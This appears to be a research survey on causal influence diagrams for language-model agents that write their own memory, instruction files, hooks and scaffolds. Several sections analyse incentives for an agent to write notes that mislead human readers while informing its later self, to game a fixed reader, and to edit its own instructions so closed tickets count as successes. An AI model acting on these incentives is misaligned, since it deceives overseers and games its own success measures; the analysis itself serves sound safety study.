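# Memory, scratchpads and self-edited scaffolds in causal models of AI agents' incentives

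## Agents that write their own state, and how causal diagrams show incentives

A language-model agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, passing it text and carrying out its outputs as actions, such as running a command or editing a file. The model's context is the text it receives in one call. The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes those calls: instructions, tools, the rules for fetching stored text, and the program that runs the loop. These agents now write to their own surroundings by leaving notes for later runs, adding lines to their future instructions, and sometimes changing the tools or the program itself. The word *write* covers any such change, from intermediate reasoning on a scratchpad to an edit of the program's source code.

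Causal influence diagrams represent decision problems, and researchers use them to work out which parts of its surroundings an agent has an incentive to influence. They are relevant to two difficult questions about text that agents write. If reading the right words will help an agent later, does it have an incentive to shape those words now? And is shaping them an ordinary action on the world or a change to the agent itself? Few published papers use these diagrams to represent language-model agents. The theorems come from work on abstract decision-makers and on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), so applying them to a notes file takes some care.

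### What a model keeps between calls

A model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, because a call does not change its weights, the numbers that training produced. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents lack the stable identity of ordinary agents. Their first reason is that the models are stateless, meaning that each query and its response stand alone unless someone puts the earlier text back into the context. In response to the objection that weights are themselves a sort of memory, they grant that weights retain information but deny that this gives the stable basis one expects of an agent's memory. This section relies only on the narrower fact that a conversation does not change the weights used in the next one.

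The interface to Anthropic's Claude models is stateless by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, so a program sends the whole conversation again with every request. The programmer can write the earlier replies in that history instead of using Claude's own. A model continuing a conversation is therefore reading a transcript, and it has no private record to check the transcript against. Anthropic also offers message threads, a beta feature in which its servers hold the conversation and each request sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. The memory in a thread is still text stored outside the model.

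Any continuity an agent has across calls thus comes from stored text and the program that controls when the agent receives it. A session is a run of the agent that starts with a fresh context, apart from what memory and the scaffold supply.

### What an agent can write

As of October 2026, Anthropic's documentation contains an example of each main kind of agent-written state, although its example of a change to the scaffold program is small.

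The shortest-lived kind is the scratchpad, text that the model writes while working on a task and reads again within that task. Current Claude models produce it as thinking blocks, which are separate from the answer and come before it. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model can also think between tool calls, evaluating each result before choosing the next step. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* says that the program must return the blocks complete and unmodified with each tool result, so the model reads its own earlier text on its next call.

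An older tool isolates what a scratchpad does. In March 2025, the software developer Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, drew attention to a tool definition from Anthropic that "does nothing at all". A call to this tool appends a thought to the log without fetching information or changing a database. Any benefit must come through later calls that read the log, so the tool is a nearly pure case of an agent writing to its own future context.

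An agent's notes file remains after the task ends. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a setup in which Claude asks to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in a directory called /memories, and the programmer's application carries out the request on storage that the programmer controls. When a programmer switches the tool on, the interface automatically adds an instruction to view the directory before doing anything else, and to assume that the context might be reset at any moment and that progress not saved in the directory may be lost. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features, and that each later session read them at the start. Each session should also update the log before it ends. Any later conversation that the application connects to the same storage can read these files.

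Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a notes file called auto memory. It is on by default in local sessions, and Claude decides what is worth saving: a user's preferences, corrections, deadlines, pointers to outside information. At the start of every conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines of the index file, or the first 25 kilobytes if that comes sooner. It leaves the detailed topic files on disk until Claude opens them. If Claude writes an index that is too long, the write succeeds, but the next session starts without the excess. A later session that reads Claude's notes may also be working for a different person. In Claude Tag, a product in public beta whose memory belongs to a channel, the whole workspace shares what Claude learns in public channels, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*.

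An instruction file differs from a notes file mainly in that it is meant to direct behaviour. Claude Code's is a plain text file named CLAUDE.md. People write most of it, but Claude can draft it when the user runs the /init command and add to it when asked. Every session in the project reads it at launch, including those of teammates if the team shares the file through version control. Anthropic warns that Claude treats such files "as context, not enforced configuration", so Claude tries to follow them, but strict compliance is not guaranteed. Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, an instruction file that other coding agents use, so a line Claude adds there may end up directing another developer's model.

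A tool library is a set of procedures that an agent can reuse. The closest equivalent in Claude Code is a skill, a packaged workflow that loads when the user invokes it or when Claude judges it relevant to the request. An optional, more elaborate version of /init explores the project, asks follow-up questions and proposes skills, which the user can review before it writes any files. Later sessions can then load those skills as needed.

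The same routine can propose hooks, which add to what the scaffold program does. A hook is a shell command that the program runs at a fixed event, such as after each file edit, regardless of what Claude decides. The "reader" of this text is a computer that executes it. A hook only attaches to the loop, but an agent with permission to edit the loop's source code could change which files the program loads, how it retrieves old notes, which model it calls or when it stops.

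This difference between text that a model reads and text that a machine executes will matter for the diagrams. A note saying "run the tests before committing" gets the tests run only if the model later decides to comply, while a hook runs them without any such decision. Both are text in files that an agent may have written, so someone who looked only at the files might well class them together.

### Causal influence diagrams

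Causal influence diagrams combine the influence diagrams of decision analysis with Judea Pearl's causal graphs. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define a diagram as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to a node already visited. Each node is a variable. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent the real-valued quantities the agent is trying to maximise. All other nodes are chance nodes, usually circles, and can represent things such as the weather or the contents of a file.

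An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws information links as dotted lines to distinguish them. For a language-model agent, the information links into a decision can naturally be read as the contents of the context at that moment. A note on line 150 of Claude Code's index file has a link into the next session's opening decision, but a note on line 250 has none unless the session opens the file and reads further.

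The graph fixes only which variables may depend on which. A full model adds a conditional probability distribution P(x | pa_X) for every node X that is not a decision, where pa_X is the set of values of X's parents, the nodes with arrows into X. Decision nodes have no distribution until the agent supplies one. That distribution is the policy, written π(d | pa_D): a rule that gives the probability of each choice d in the light of what the decision-maker observes, and of nothing else. Once a policy is in place, every variable in the model has a definite probability distribution, and one can compute the expected utility of the policy,

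V(π) = E[sum of all utility nodes | π].

An optimal policy is one that maximizes V. In this literature, questions about an agent's incentives are questions about optimal policies. Whether a real system comes close to one is a separate, empirical question. Everitt and colleagues note in the reward-tampering paper that their analysis is chiefly relevant to systems capable enough to use the opportunities a diagram reveals. Language models pose a further difficulty because they come without a specified utility node. The person drawing the diagram chooses one, such as the reward used in training or success at the task, and every conclusion depends on that choice.

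An agent that reads its notes, acts and then updates them seems to require a circular diagram, which the definition forbids. The standard remedy is to give a changing variable a separate node for each point in time, so that the notes before Tuesday's session and the notes after it are different nodes with an arrow between them. One must also decide how much activity a single decision node covers. If each decision node covers a whole session, the scratchpad is part of that node and the diagram does not show it separately. If each decision node covers one model call, the scratchpad is a chance node between two decisions, like a notes file on a shorter timescale. Both diagrams are valid, but only the second can show an incentive concerning the scratchpad.

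### The path rule

The main result used below is that an agent can benefit from influencing a variable X only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its utility. A directed path follows the arrows forwards all the way. The path from the decision to X lets the agent affect X, and the path from X to utility lets X affect something the agent is maximising.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this into a theorem for diagrams with a single decision D. They first need a definition of using a variable as a tool. Suppose the agent had two copies of its decision, one of which affected the world only by way of X while the other affected everything else. If changing the first copy would change expected utility, then the control of X matters in its own right. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy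 and in some situation pa_D that the agent might observe,

E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D],

where U stands for total utility and U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under the choice d, with all else as it was. (The inequality has to hold for some choice d.) The theorem states that a graph is compatible with such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from D through X to a utility node.

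The "only if" half has a short proof. If no directed path leads from D to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so X_d equals X. If no directed path leads from X to U, then U has the same value whatever X is. Either way, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the incentive cannot exist.

The paper's example is a system that picks posts to show to a user and earns utility for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the opinions lie on a directed path from decision to utility. The system may therefore have an incentive to change them, for instance by stirring up strong emotions that make clicking easier to predict. The proposed repair leaves the system's abilities unchanged but rewards it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but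 the diagram no longer has a path from those opinions to the utility. The system keeps its incentive to control predicted clicks, which is desirable because it leads the system to deliver useful content. The redesign depends on the model representing the user's original preferences, so if the effects of earlier posts leak into its training data, the path from opinions to utility returns.

The absence of a path rules out an incentive, but the presence of a path doesn't prove there is one, because an arrow means only that one variable *can* depend on another. A conditional distribution can be the same for every value of one of its inputs. For this reason Everitt and colleagues, in the reward-tampering paper, hold that a diagram can establish the absence of instrumental goals but never their presence. The "if" half of the *Agent Incentives* theorem establishes only that, where a path exists,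 *some* choice of probabilities and utilities on that graph produces an incentive. The system at hand may have different ones.

Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that the graph does not show how strong an incentive is. Whoever draws the graph must also know the causal structure beforehand. This is easier than usual for agent-written state, since the developer decides which program loads which file and often publishes that information. A more serious limitation here is that causal diagrams have a fixed set of arrows, so they do not easily represent causal relationships that change as events unfold. For example, an agent that rewrites its own retrieval rule changes which notes can affect which later decisions.

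### A repair agent that leaves itself a note

In an invented example, an agent repairs a computer system over two sessions. In session 1 it observes a fault F, which is in the database or the network with probability 1/2 each, and writes a note M. In session 2 it observes only M and chooses a repair D2. The utility U is 1 if the repair fits the fault and 0 if it does not.

Call the decision about what to write D1. The diagram then has five nodes and five arrows:

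- F → D1, an information link, because the agent knows the fault when it writes.
- D1 → M, because the choice of words determines the stored note.
- M → D2, an information link, because the note is in the context of session 2.
- D2 → U and F → U, because success depends on both the repair and the fault.

No arrow runs from F to D2, because the agent can no longer see the fault in session 2. The note is useful only because knowledge of the fault can't reach the repair any other way.

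Under the path rule, the graph allows an incentive to influence the note, M, because the note lies on the directed path D1 → M → D2 → U from the write to the utility. The graph rules out an incentive to influence the fault, F, because no arrow leads to F from either decision, even though F affects U and the agent might benefit from controlling it. Writing the note also sets a timestamp. If session 2 sees only the words of the note, no path leads from the timestamp to U, and the agent's effect on the timestamp is only a by-product. However, Claude Code records the time of writing in many of its memory files, which shows Claude how current a stored fact is. Adding that information link to the diagram would put the timestamp on a path to U, and the graph would no longer rule out an incentive to influence it.

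The path does not show that the note is worth influencing. For that one needs the numbers. Assume that storage is perfect, so that M is exactly what the agent wrote, and let π1 and π2 be the policies for the two decisions. Expected utility is

V = 1/2 × Σ_m [π1(m | database) × π2(database | m) + π1(m | network) × π2(network | m)],

where the sum runs over all the notes the agent might write. If session 1 names the true fault and session 2 repairs whatever the note names, both products equal 1 for the right note and V = 1. If session 1 leaves the same blank note in either case, V is 1/2 times the sum of π2(database | blank) and π2(network | blank). Those two probabilities add up to 1, so V = 1/2 however cleverly session 2 chooses. The difference between a good note and an empty one is half a unit of utility.

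If session 2 instead always repairs the database, whatever it reads, the graph stays the same but V is 1/2 for every possible note. The agent then has no incentive to write one note rather than another. The path D1 → M → D2 → U is still there, because an arrow from M to D2 means only that D2 may depend on M. The same five arrows therefore don't determine whether the note is valuable.

The example also does not quite fit the theorem, because it has two decisions and the proof covers one. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post from their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, describe two ways around this. The first is to fix the policies for all decisions but one. In the repair example, D2 then in effect becomes a chance node with distribution π2, and the theorem applies to D1. If session 2 trusts the note and the fault is in the database, a note that said "network" would lower utility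 from 1 to 0 through M alone, which meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive. The second is to treat the choice of both policies as one large decision made in advance. This gives the best joint arrangement and a value of 1, but we can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to.

Everitt and colleagues see drawbacks in both procedures. Policies adapt, so an analysis that freezes one of them may describe a situation that would not persist. Choosing all the policies together makes sense only if a single agent chooses them. Both concerns matter in practice for language-model agents. The two sessions call the same model, so training that changes how it writes notes may well change how it reads them. And the question in dispute is whether the writer in session 1 and the reader in session 2 make up a single agent.

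Perrier and Bennett treat external memory as another form of context, which leaves the underlying model unchanged. But when two agents run on one model with partly overlapping memory stores, it can be unclear whether they are distinct agents or different views of one system. Perrier and Bennett add that complicated code can make it hard to tell an agent from its tools. In such cases, someone has to decide which nodes of a causal influence diagram count as the agent's decisions, whose utility is at stake, and what belongs to the policy rather than to the world it responds to, because the arrows alone do not settle these questions.

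In the repair example, all of this depends on how the diagram treats the note, M. M may lie outside the agent, like the database and the network, in which case writing it is one more action, useful because it makes a later observation informative. M may instead be part of the agent, in which case writing it changes the rule by which the agent will choose its repair. Some diagrams represent that rule with a separate mechanism node. Or session 1 and session 2 may be two decision-makers in a multi-agent diagram, with M as a message from one to the other.

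## The view that memory is part of the environment

On the environment view, writing the note in the repair example changes a stored object but not the agent. The model has the same weights and would respond to any given context with the same probabilities. Writing the note helps because the agent reads it later.

Several papers on language-model memory set up their equations this way. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes each step of an agent with two equations. With the notation slightly simplified, they are

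action_t = π_θ(x_t, Read(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = Write(M_t, x_t, action_t, feedback_t),

where x_t is the latest input, g_t stands for the active goals and θ for the model's weights. The memory M_t changes as the agent works, while the policy π_θ stays fixed and receives whatever Read fetches. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) has a similar equation and stresses that memory affects behaviour through what the agent retrieves, not through updates to θ. *AtomMem* (2026) states outright that memory is a controllable component of the environment. Its agent chooses a pair of actions at each step, one for the task and one for the memory. Reading is among the memory actions, so the agent sees only the entries it looks up.

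If memory is treated as part of the environment, standard tools can explain why an agent would write notes at all. This is a better argument for the view than a choice of notation, which proves little by itself.

### Perfect recall, and what happens without it

Traditional influence diagrams assume perfect recall, or "no forgetting", which means that whoever makes a decision knows every earlier decision and everything known when it was made. In the graph, each decision receives arrows from all earlier decisions and their parents. Perfect recall would add two arrows to the repair example, F → D2 and D1 → D2. The agent would then know the fault in session 2, choose the right repair and earn utility 1 whatever the note contained, so it would have no reason to write the note.

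Language-model agents rarely have perfect recall. Each session starts with a fresh context, and in a long session the program may cut or summarise earlier text to make room. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) introduced limited-memory influence diagrams, which allow for this. In these diagrams, the parents of a decision node are exactly the variables that the decision-maker knows and takes into account at that point. Anything else is lost unless some other variable carries it forward. The repair diagram, which has no arrow from F to D2, is of this kind.

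Their main example is a farmer who keeps a pig for four months. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig for a disease, and the farmer decides whether to pay 100 Danish kroner for an injection. The pig sells for 1000 kroner if it is healthy at the end and for 300 if it is not. A farmer who remembers all the tests and injections can expect 729 kroner from the best strategy. A farmer who keeps no records, and knows only the pig's age and this month's test, can expect 727 by not injecting in the first month and then injecting whenever the test is positive. Full records are therefore worth only 2 kroner a pig. An agent without perfect recall may have an incentive to write things down, but that incentive may be very small.

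Lauritzen and Nilsson intended their diagrams for both forgetful decision-makers and teams whose members can't tell each other everything. The same graph can represent either, so we can't determine from the graph whether the two repair sessions belong to one agent.

### Writes as explicit actions

Research on partially observed problems, in which an agent's observations don't fully reveal the state of the world, has treated writing to memory as an action for decades. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) gave a reinforcement-learning agent extra actions that set or clear bits in an external memory, and included those bits in its input. In one task, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point. It can't see whether it is loaded, and the stretch between the two points looks the same on the outward and return journeys. One bit of memory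 is enough to solve the task. The cart sets the bit on unloading, clears it on loading, and reads it to choose which way to go. The cart's policy is still memoryless, in that it depends only on the current observation, but that observation now includes a record of the past.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The act of remembering*, state this idea in general form. They take a partially observed environment with observations O and actions A, and attach a memory with possible contents M and writing actions W. The agent now observes a pair from M × O and chooses a pair from A × W. They prove that the combination is itself a standard partially observed environment, so existing theory applies to it. They also prove that if the memory can hold enough, the best memoryless policy in the combined environment does as well as the best policy with access to the whole history.

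This theorem gives the view strong formal support, because it means that nothing is lost by moving memory out of the agent. However, it concerns only the best policy, and Toro Icarte and colleagues also prove that learning may not reach that policy, even with a large enough memory. The theorem also does not show that this is the only correct place for the boundary. Peshkin and colleagues describe their agent as having two components, the memory bits and a learner that reads and sets them. The bits are external to the learner but internal to the "entire agent". *AtomMem* likewise refers to an "internal memory state" while assigning it to the environment.

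Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* that agents can also use the environment as memory without having a notes file. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some different observation came earlier, as a folded page corner shows that someone has been reading. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be dropped from that history without losing any information about what comes next. They then trained simple learners to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. A learner with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see a marked shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. The experimenters supplied that path, but in another experiment the path formed during the interaction. Martin and colleagues report that leaving a trail was enough to produce the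 effect, without the agent intending it.

A coding agent leaves trails of this sort all the time. The next session can learn what the last one was doing from a half-finished function or a failing test, much as it would from a progress log. Anyone who counts the log as part of the agent has to explain why the half-finished function isn't part of it too. The environment view avoids this question because it places both outside the agent.

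### The informativeness result

The path rule allows an incentive to influence the note, but a further result narrows down what that incentive could be for. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues state that if every path from an observation O to utility passes through at least one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence O is to make O more informative about some other variable.

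If the agent's actions stay fixed, changing O changes nothing the agent cares about. So O can raise utility only by leading the agent to act differently, and acting differently helps only if the new action better fits some fact that affects utility.

The result goes back to the 2019 paper on agent incentives, where Everitt and colleagues separate incentives for direct control from incentives for information. Their example is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, using a fitness tracker's step count as a guide to physical activity. Influencing the person's activity would be useful because activity affects fitness directly. Updating the tracker's firmware would be useful because a more accurate step count leads to a better recommendation, but inflating the count would not improve fitness.

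An incentive of the second kind requires two connections between the variable and utility. The first is a directed path through the decision. The second does not simply follow the arrows forwards, and the decision-maker's other information must not block it. In the repair example, the first connection is M → D2 → U and the second is M ← D1 ← F → U, because the note reflects the fault and the fault affects success. Under perfect recall, the agent already knows F in session 2, which blocks the second connection and leaves the note useless.

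The 2019 theorem covers a single decision, so applying it here again requires freezing one of the two policies. With the writer's policy frozen, the theorem applies to M, and the only reason to want a different note is that it would be more informative. With the *reader's* policy frozen, the path from M to U no longer passes through a decision, so the informativeness result does not apply. The writer's best note is then whatever gets this particular reader to make the right repair. If the reader ignores any note that lacks the word "urgent", the writer has a reason to add it, even though it carries no information about the fault.

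The second case already exists in practice. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) models memory writing as a sequence of actions in which the writer sees the task, the old memory and the current item in a stream, and then rewrites the memory. A fixed reader uses the result. If F(m, c) is the reader's expected utility on item c given memory m, the writer's return from step t onwards is

G_t = F(m_t, c_t) + F(m_{t+1}, c_{t+1}) + … + F(m_N, c_N).

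Such a writer gains from anything that raises this reader's scores. That will often be accurate, relevant text, but the formula rewards a higher score even when the text is inaccurate. So the claim that an agent writes only to inform itself assumes that the later session has the same utility as the writer and chooses well by it.

### What the note is worth

That assumption can be applied to the repair example, where expected utility is 0.5 without a note and 1 with a reliable one. If faulty storage swaps the words "database" and "network" with probability 0.2, Session 2 will be right with probability 0.8 by following the note, 0.2 by doing the opposite, and 0.5 by ignoring it. Following the note is best, so expected utility with the faulty note is 0.8, which is 0.3 more than with no note.

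The agent would also benefit from better storage, which is this example's version of the tracker firmware. If it could keep three copies that flip independently, and session 2 went with the majority, the chance of a correct repair would be

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

When the flipping probability is q, a reader that knows q earns the larger of q and 1 − q. This value is lowest at q = 0.5, where the note gives no information about the fault. It rises back to 1 at q = 1, because a reader that knows the note is always wrong can learn as much from it as from a note that is always right.

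An agent could deliberately write notes that mislead outsiders but inform its later self. Suppose session 1 writes "network" for a database fault and "database" for a network fault, and session 2 knows the code. Expected utility is 1, the same as with plain words. A person who opened the file would draw the wrong conclusion every time, but U does not depend on what that person believes. The agent therefore has an incentive to inform its later self, but not necessarily to tell outsiders the truth. Plain words are better only if the later session might not know the code, because a session that took the reversed note literally would get a utility of 0.

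In this example, misinforming the later self is a mistake. It can benefit the agent only in a different structure, such as one that combines a delusion box (a device in a thought experiment that lets an agent set its own observations) with a utility computed from those observations. But an agent that is still learning can make the mistake repeatedly. In a test problem that Toro Icarte and colleagues use, an agent wants to reach a cookie, but a hidden force turns nine out of ten upward moves into downward ones until the agent presses a button. The agent has one bit in which to record whether the force is off. If it records "off" without pressing the button, the force stays on. But the learner has come to expect high reward whenever the bit is set to "off", so it treats the false entry as progress.

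Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that this freedom makes learning unstable. They propose buffers that let the agent choose whether to save an observation but not change its content. These buffers did better than the free bit on the cookie problem. On a harder set of navigation tasks, agents with six-slot buffers succeeded, while agents with a standard recurrent network, a common form of built-in memory, did no better than chance.

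### Memory that something else can alter

If memory is part of the environment, the environment can change it. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) works out some consequences for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. In their model, the environment can alter the agent's memory but not its code. At every step, the environment's output becomes the agent's entire memory. That output may be the existing record with the latest action and observation added, or it may be any other record.

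They call a remembered history true if it has one entry for each step that has occurred and each version of the memory extends the previous one without changing it. Any other history is counterfeit. A deterministic agent can detect some counterfeits by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions given the recorded observations. If it would not have, the history is counterfeit.

Passing the check does little to show that the agent's record is intact. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the record grow unaltered for a fixed number of steps, deletes the most recent half of those entries, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. The check finds nothing because every action still on record is one the agent would have taken, even though the number of alterations grows in proportion to the time elapsed.

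A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing steps, so they also consider forged histories of the right length, though their arguments here are not full proofs. An agent that seeks reward, or one that seeks to predict its observations, becomes predictable in some environments. The environment can then compute what the agent would have done in a history that never happened, and can keep substituting such histories without limit. An agent that seeks knowledge is harder to predict, and they argue that an environment could fool it only finitely many times, although they admit a gap in the argument.

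Language-model agents are exposed to a simpler version of this. As Anthropic's documentation explains, a programmer can write the "earlier replies" in a conversation, and a later session may read notes that someone else has edited. An agent that finds text it would be unlikely to have written has evidence of forgery but not proof, because a model that samples its output gives some probability to a great many replies. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could verify its own history.

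They do prove something else about random policies. There is an environment in which every deterministic policy earns an average reward of 0 while a uniformly random one earns a positive average. It works as follows:

- After each of the first two steps, the environment sets the agent's memory to the same content, o₀, which carries reward 0. It keeps its own record of the action the agent took at step 2.
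- At every later step, it compares the agent's action with that recorded action. If they match, it sets the memory to o₀ again, with reward 0. If they differ, it sets the memory to o₁, which carries reward 1.

A deterministic agent always takes the same action when its memory contains o₀. At step 3 it therefore repeats its action from step 2, gets no reward and has o₀ in memory again, and this repeats forever. An agent that picks uniformly among the |A| available actions will sometimes pick a different one and get a reward. Orseau and Ring give its average reward as 1/|A|, but in the environment they define, the random agent avoids the recorded action with probability 1 − 1/|A|, so that should be its average. The two values are equal when there are two actions, and the theorem holds with either.

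This is consistent with the earlier work on limited memory, which gives each decision node its own policy. Lauritzen and Nilsson show that for any given decision, some non-random policy is among the best, whatever the policies at the other decisions. So in a diagram with finitely many decisions, one can replace random policies with non-random ones, node by node, without losing utility. With a separate policy for each node, the agent could take one action at step 2 and another at every step after it, and earn 1 each time from step 3 on. The agent in the theorem instead applies one rule at every step and can't tell the steps apart.

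Language-model agents resemble the second case because every session calls the same model. They have two ways out of the trap. Sampling makes their choices partly random, and a date or session counter in the context would let the same rule produce different actions at different times. But if the counter is stored in the notes file, anything that can alter the notes can also alter the counter.

### Instructions as inputs

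Everything so far treats a note as a report of some fact, but an instruction file seems to do more. A writer who leaves the instruction "Run the tests before committing" is telling the next session what to do, not reporting a hidden fault. If the session complies, the writer has in effect made the later decision in advance. It seems wrong to describe that as improving an observation.

On this view, an instruction stored in memory is still an input. It reaches the model as text in the context, alongside the user's request and the contents of files. In the equation from *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, it would enter through the same retrieval term as any other stored text. The model's policy, the rule that gives a probability for each action in each context, does not change. Similarly, we do not usually say that someone who sets an alarm has modified their own character. Whether a change of input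 and a change of policy can be formally equivalent is a separate question. An instruction can also carry information. If the agent discovered in session 1 that untested commits break the build, the instruction "run the tests" passes on the useful part of that discovery.

This view is convincing for text that a later session weighs before acting, but weaker for instructions that tell the reader nothing new. The informativeness result implies that an ideal reader who already knew all the relevant facts would gain nothing from being told what to do. If a developer finds such instructions useful, the reader probably overlooks things or complies without weighing the reasons. The right diagram for that reader is the one with its policy frozen, where the writer has an incentive to get a response as well as to inform.

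The reply does not cover text that a machine executes, such as a hook. A hook takes effect without any later decision, so the informativeness result does not apply to it. Under the environment view, writing a hook can still count as an ordinary action, like installing an automatic sprinkler, but the incentive is now for direct control.

The view is hardest to defend when an agent edits its scaffold program. In the survey's two equations, the contents of memory vary while Read, Write and π_θ stay the same, so it was natural to say that the agent had not changed. But an agent that rewrites its own retrieval rule changes Read, and one that changes which model the program calls replaces π_θ.

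## The view that editing memory or scaffolding is self-modification

On the self-modification view, the agent is the whole system that acts, including the model, its instructions, notes and tools, and the program that runs the loop. The model edits a repository or answers a customer only as part of this system, and a change to the system's instruction file can alter how it responds to every later task.

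The equations of the environment view can express this too. Write π_θ(a | x, M) for the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a, given input x and stored text M. If M stays fixed, this becomes a rule from inputs to actions:

Π_M(a | x) = π_θ(a | x, M).

Π_M meets the definition of a policy. When an agent adds "run the tests before committing" to its instructions, M becomes M′, and Π_M′ can differ from Π_M on any task that involves a commit. The weights stay the same, but they too are only a file that a program loads. The obvious difference is that the agent can write to the instructions and not to the weights, which hardly shows that the instructions lie outside the agent. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, uses "policy" for all the components of a learner that can change. In an agent with frozen weights, those components are the notes, the instructions and the scaffold.

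*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes an agent for which taking a note is self-modification by definition. The agent's policy sees only the latest observation and outputs an action together with the policy for the next step, so the agent can keep a memory only in its next policy. In one example, the next policy is identical to the current one except that the last observation is written into it.

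### Actions with two parts

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn the idea into a general model. At each step t the agent chooses a pair

a_t = (ǎ_t, π_{t+1}),

where ǎ_t is an act in the world and π_{t+1} is the policy that will choose the next action. The world responds with an observation, and then π_{t+1} takes over. An agent that always picks its current policy as the next one never modifies itself. In a variant of the model, the second part of the action is a utility function u_{t+1}, and the next policy is one that is optimal for u_{t+1}.

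Strictly speaking, the agent picks the name of a policy, because there are too many policies for each to have a name. Everitt and colleagues suggest using strings of text as names and a program interpreter to turn each string into a policy. They do not apply this to language-model agents, but it is easy to do so by treating the instruction file as the name and the model with its scaffold as the interpreter. The same file may then name a different policy after the developer switches to a new model.

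The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent can make any modification that has a name, at any time. This deliberately overstates what real systems can do, since an agent that declines every opportunity to harm itself would also decline a smaller number of them. The second is modification independence, which means that the agent's beliefs and utilities depend on acts in the world and on observations but never on the modification itself, so an edit matters only through what later policies do. A notes file violates this assumption if a supervisor reads it and reacts, or if a longer file takes more resources to load.

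Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm changes its response to a given state as it learns, but it follows one policy from complete histories to actions. By that standard, a language-model agent with fixed rules for storing and retrieving notes also follows one policy, because its notes are a product of its history. This is a serious objection to the self-modification view. However, the standard excludes too much if applied everywhere, because Everitt and colleagues prove that, under modification independence, every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that performs the same acts in the world, with the same value, and modifies nothing. The self-modification view therefore needs "policy" to mean Π_M, the rule the system applies with its present notes. That meaning is reasonable for an agent that lacks access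 to its complete history in later sessions.

### Three ways of valuing an edit

Whether an agent will edit itself depends on the standard by which it judges the future and on the policy it expects to be acting then. With h′ for the history after the next observation and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1, Everitt and colleagues define three ways of valuing an action:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[u_{t+1}(h′) + γ V^π(h′)]. The agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point.
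- Ignorant: Q = E[u_t(h′) + γ V_t^π(h′)]. It judges by its present utility function and expects its present policy π to go on choosing.
- Realistic: Q = E[u_t(h′) + γ V_t^{π_{t+1}}(h′)]. It judges by its present utility function and expects the modified policy to choose.

For example, suppose a support agent's present standard is the number of customers' problems it solves, and it can add the line "count every closed ticket as a success" to its instructions. If it leaves the instructions alone, later sessions will solve 6 of the next 10 problems. If it adds the line, they will close all 10 tickets but solve only 4 problems. That outcome scores 4 by the present standard and 10 by the new one.

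| Valuer | Standard | Policy it expects to act | Value without the edit | Value with the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 6 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present | Modified | 6 | 4 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit because it will rate the result highly afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove a more extreme version, in which the agent can adopt a utility function that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. Adopting it at every step is optimal whatever else the agent does, because the total, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), is the highest any plan can reach. In their illustration, a chess-playing agent finds that its text interface accepts a command to reset its utility function, and it stops caring about chess. They note that an equivalent result holds for a hedonistic agent that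 correctly predicts its changed behaviour, so better foresight would not help. They see the danger in systems built to optimise the utility of each step as it comes. A support agent would come close to this if its developer trained it on each session's count of successes.

The ignorant agent has no reason to want or avoid the new standard. According to the theorem for this case, two policies that differ only in one modification have the same ignorant value, provided that the available policies do not depend on past modifications. Any small advantage can therefore decide the choice. Suppose the new line replaces a long checklist and so saves 0.5 in running costs. (This departs slightly from the theorem, in which utility can't depend on the edit itself.) The agent expects 6.5 if it edits and 6 if it doesn't, so it edits. It then receives 4.5, because its later sessions do not behave as it assumed.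 Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still choose by the ignorant formula, so the mistake need not come from a lack of knowledge. In the later reward-tampering paper, they drew a similar distinction between TI-considering and TI-ignoring planning (TI stands for time-inconsistency).

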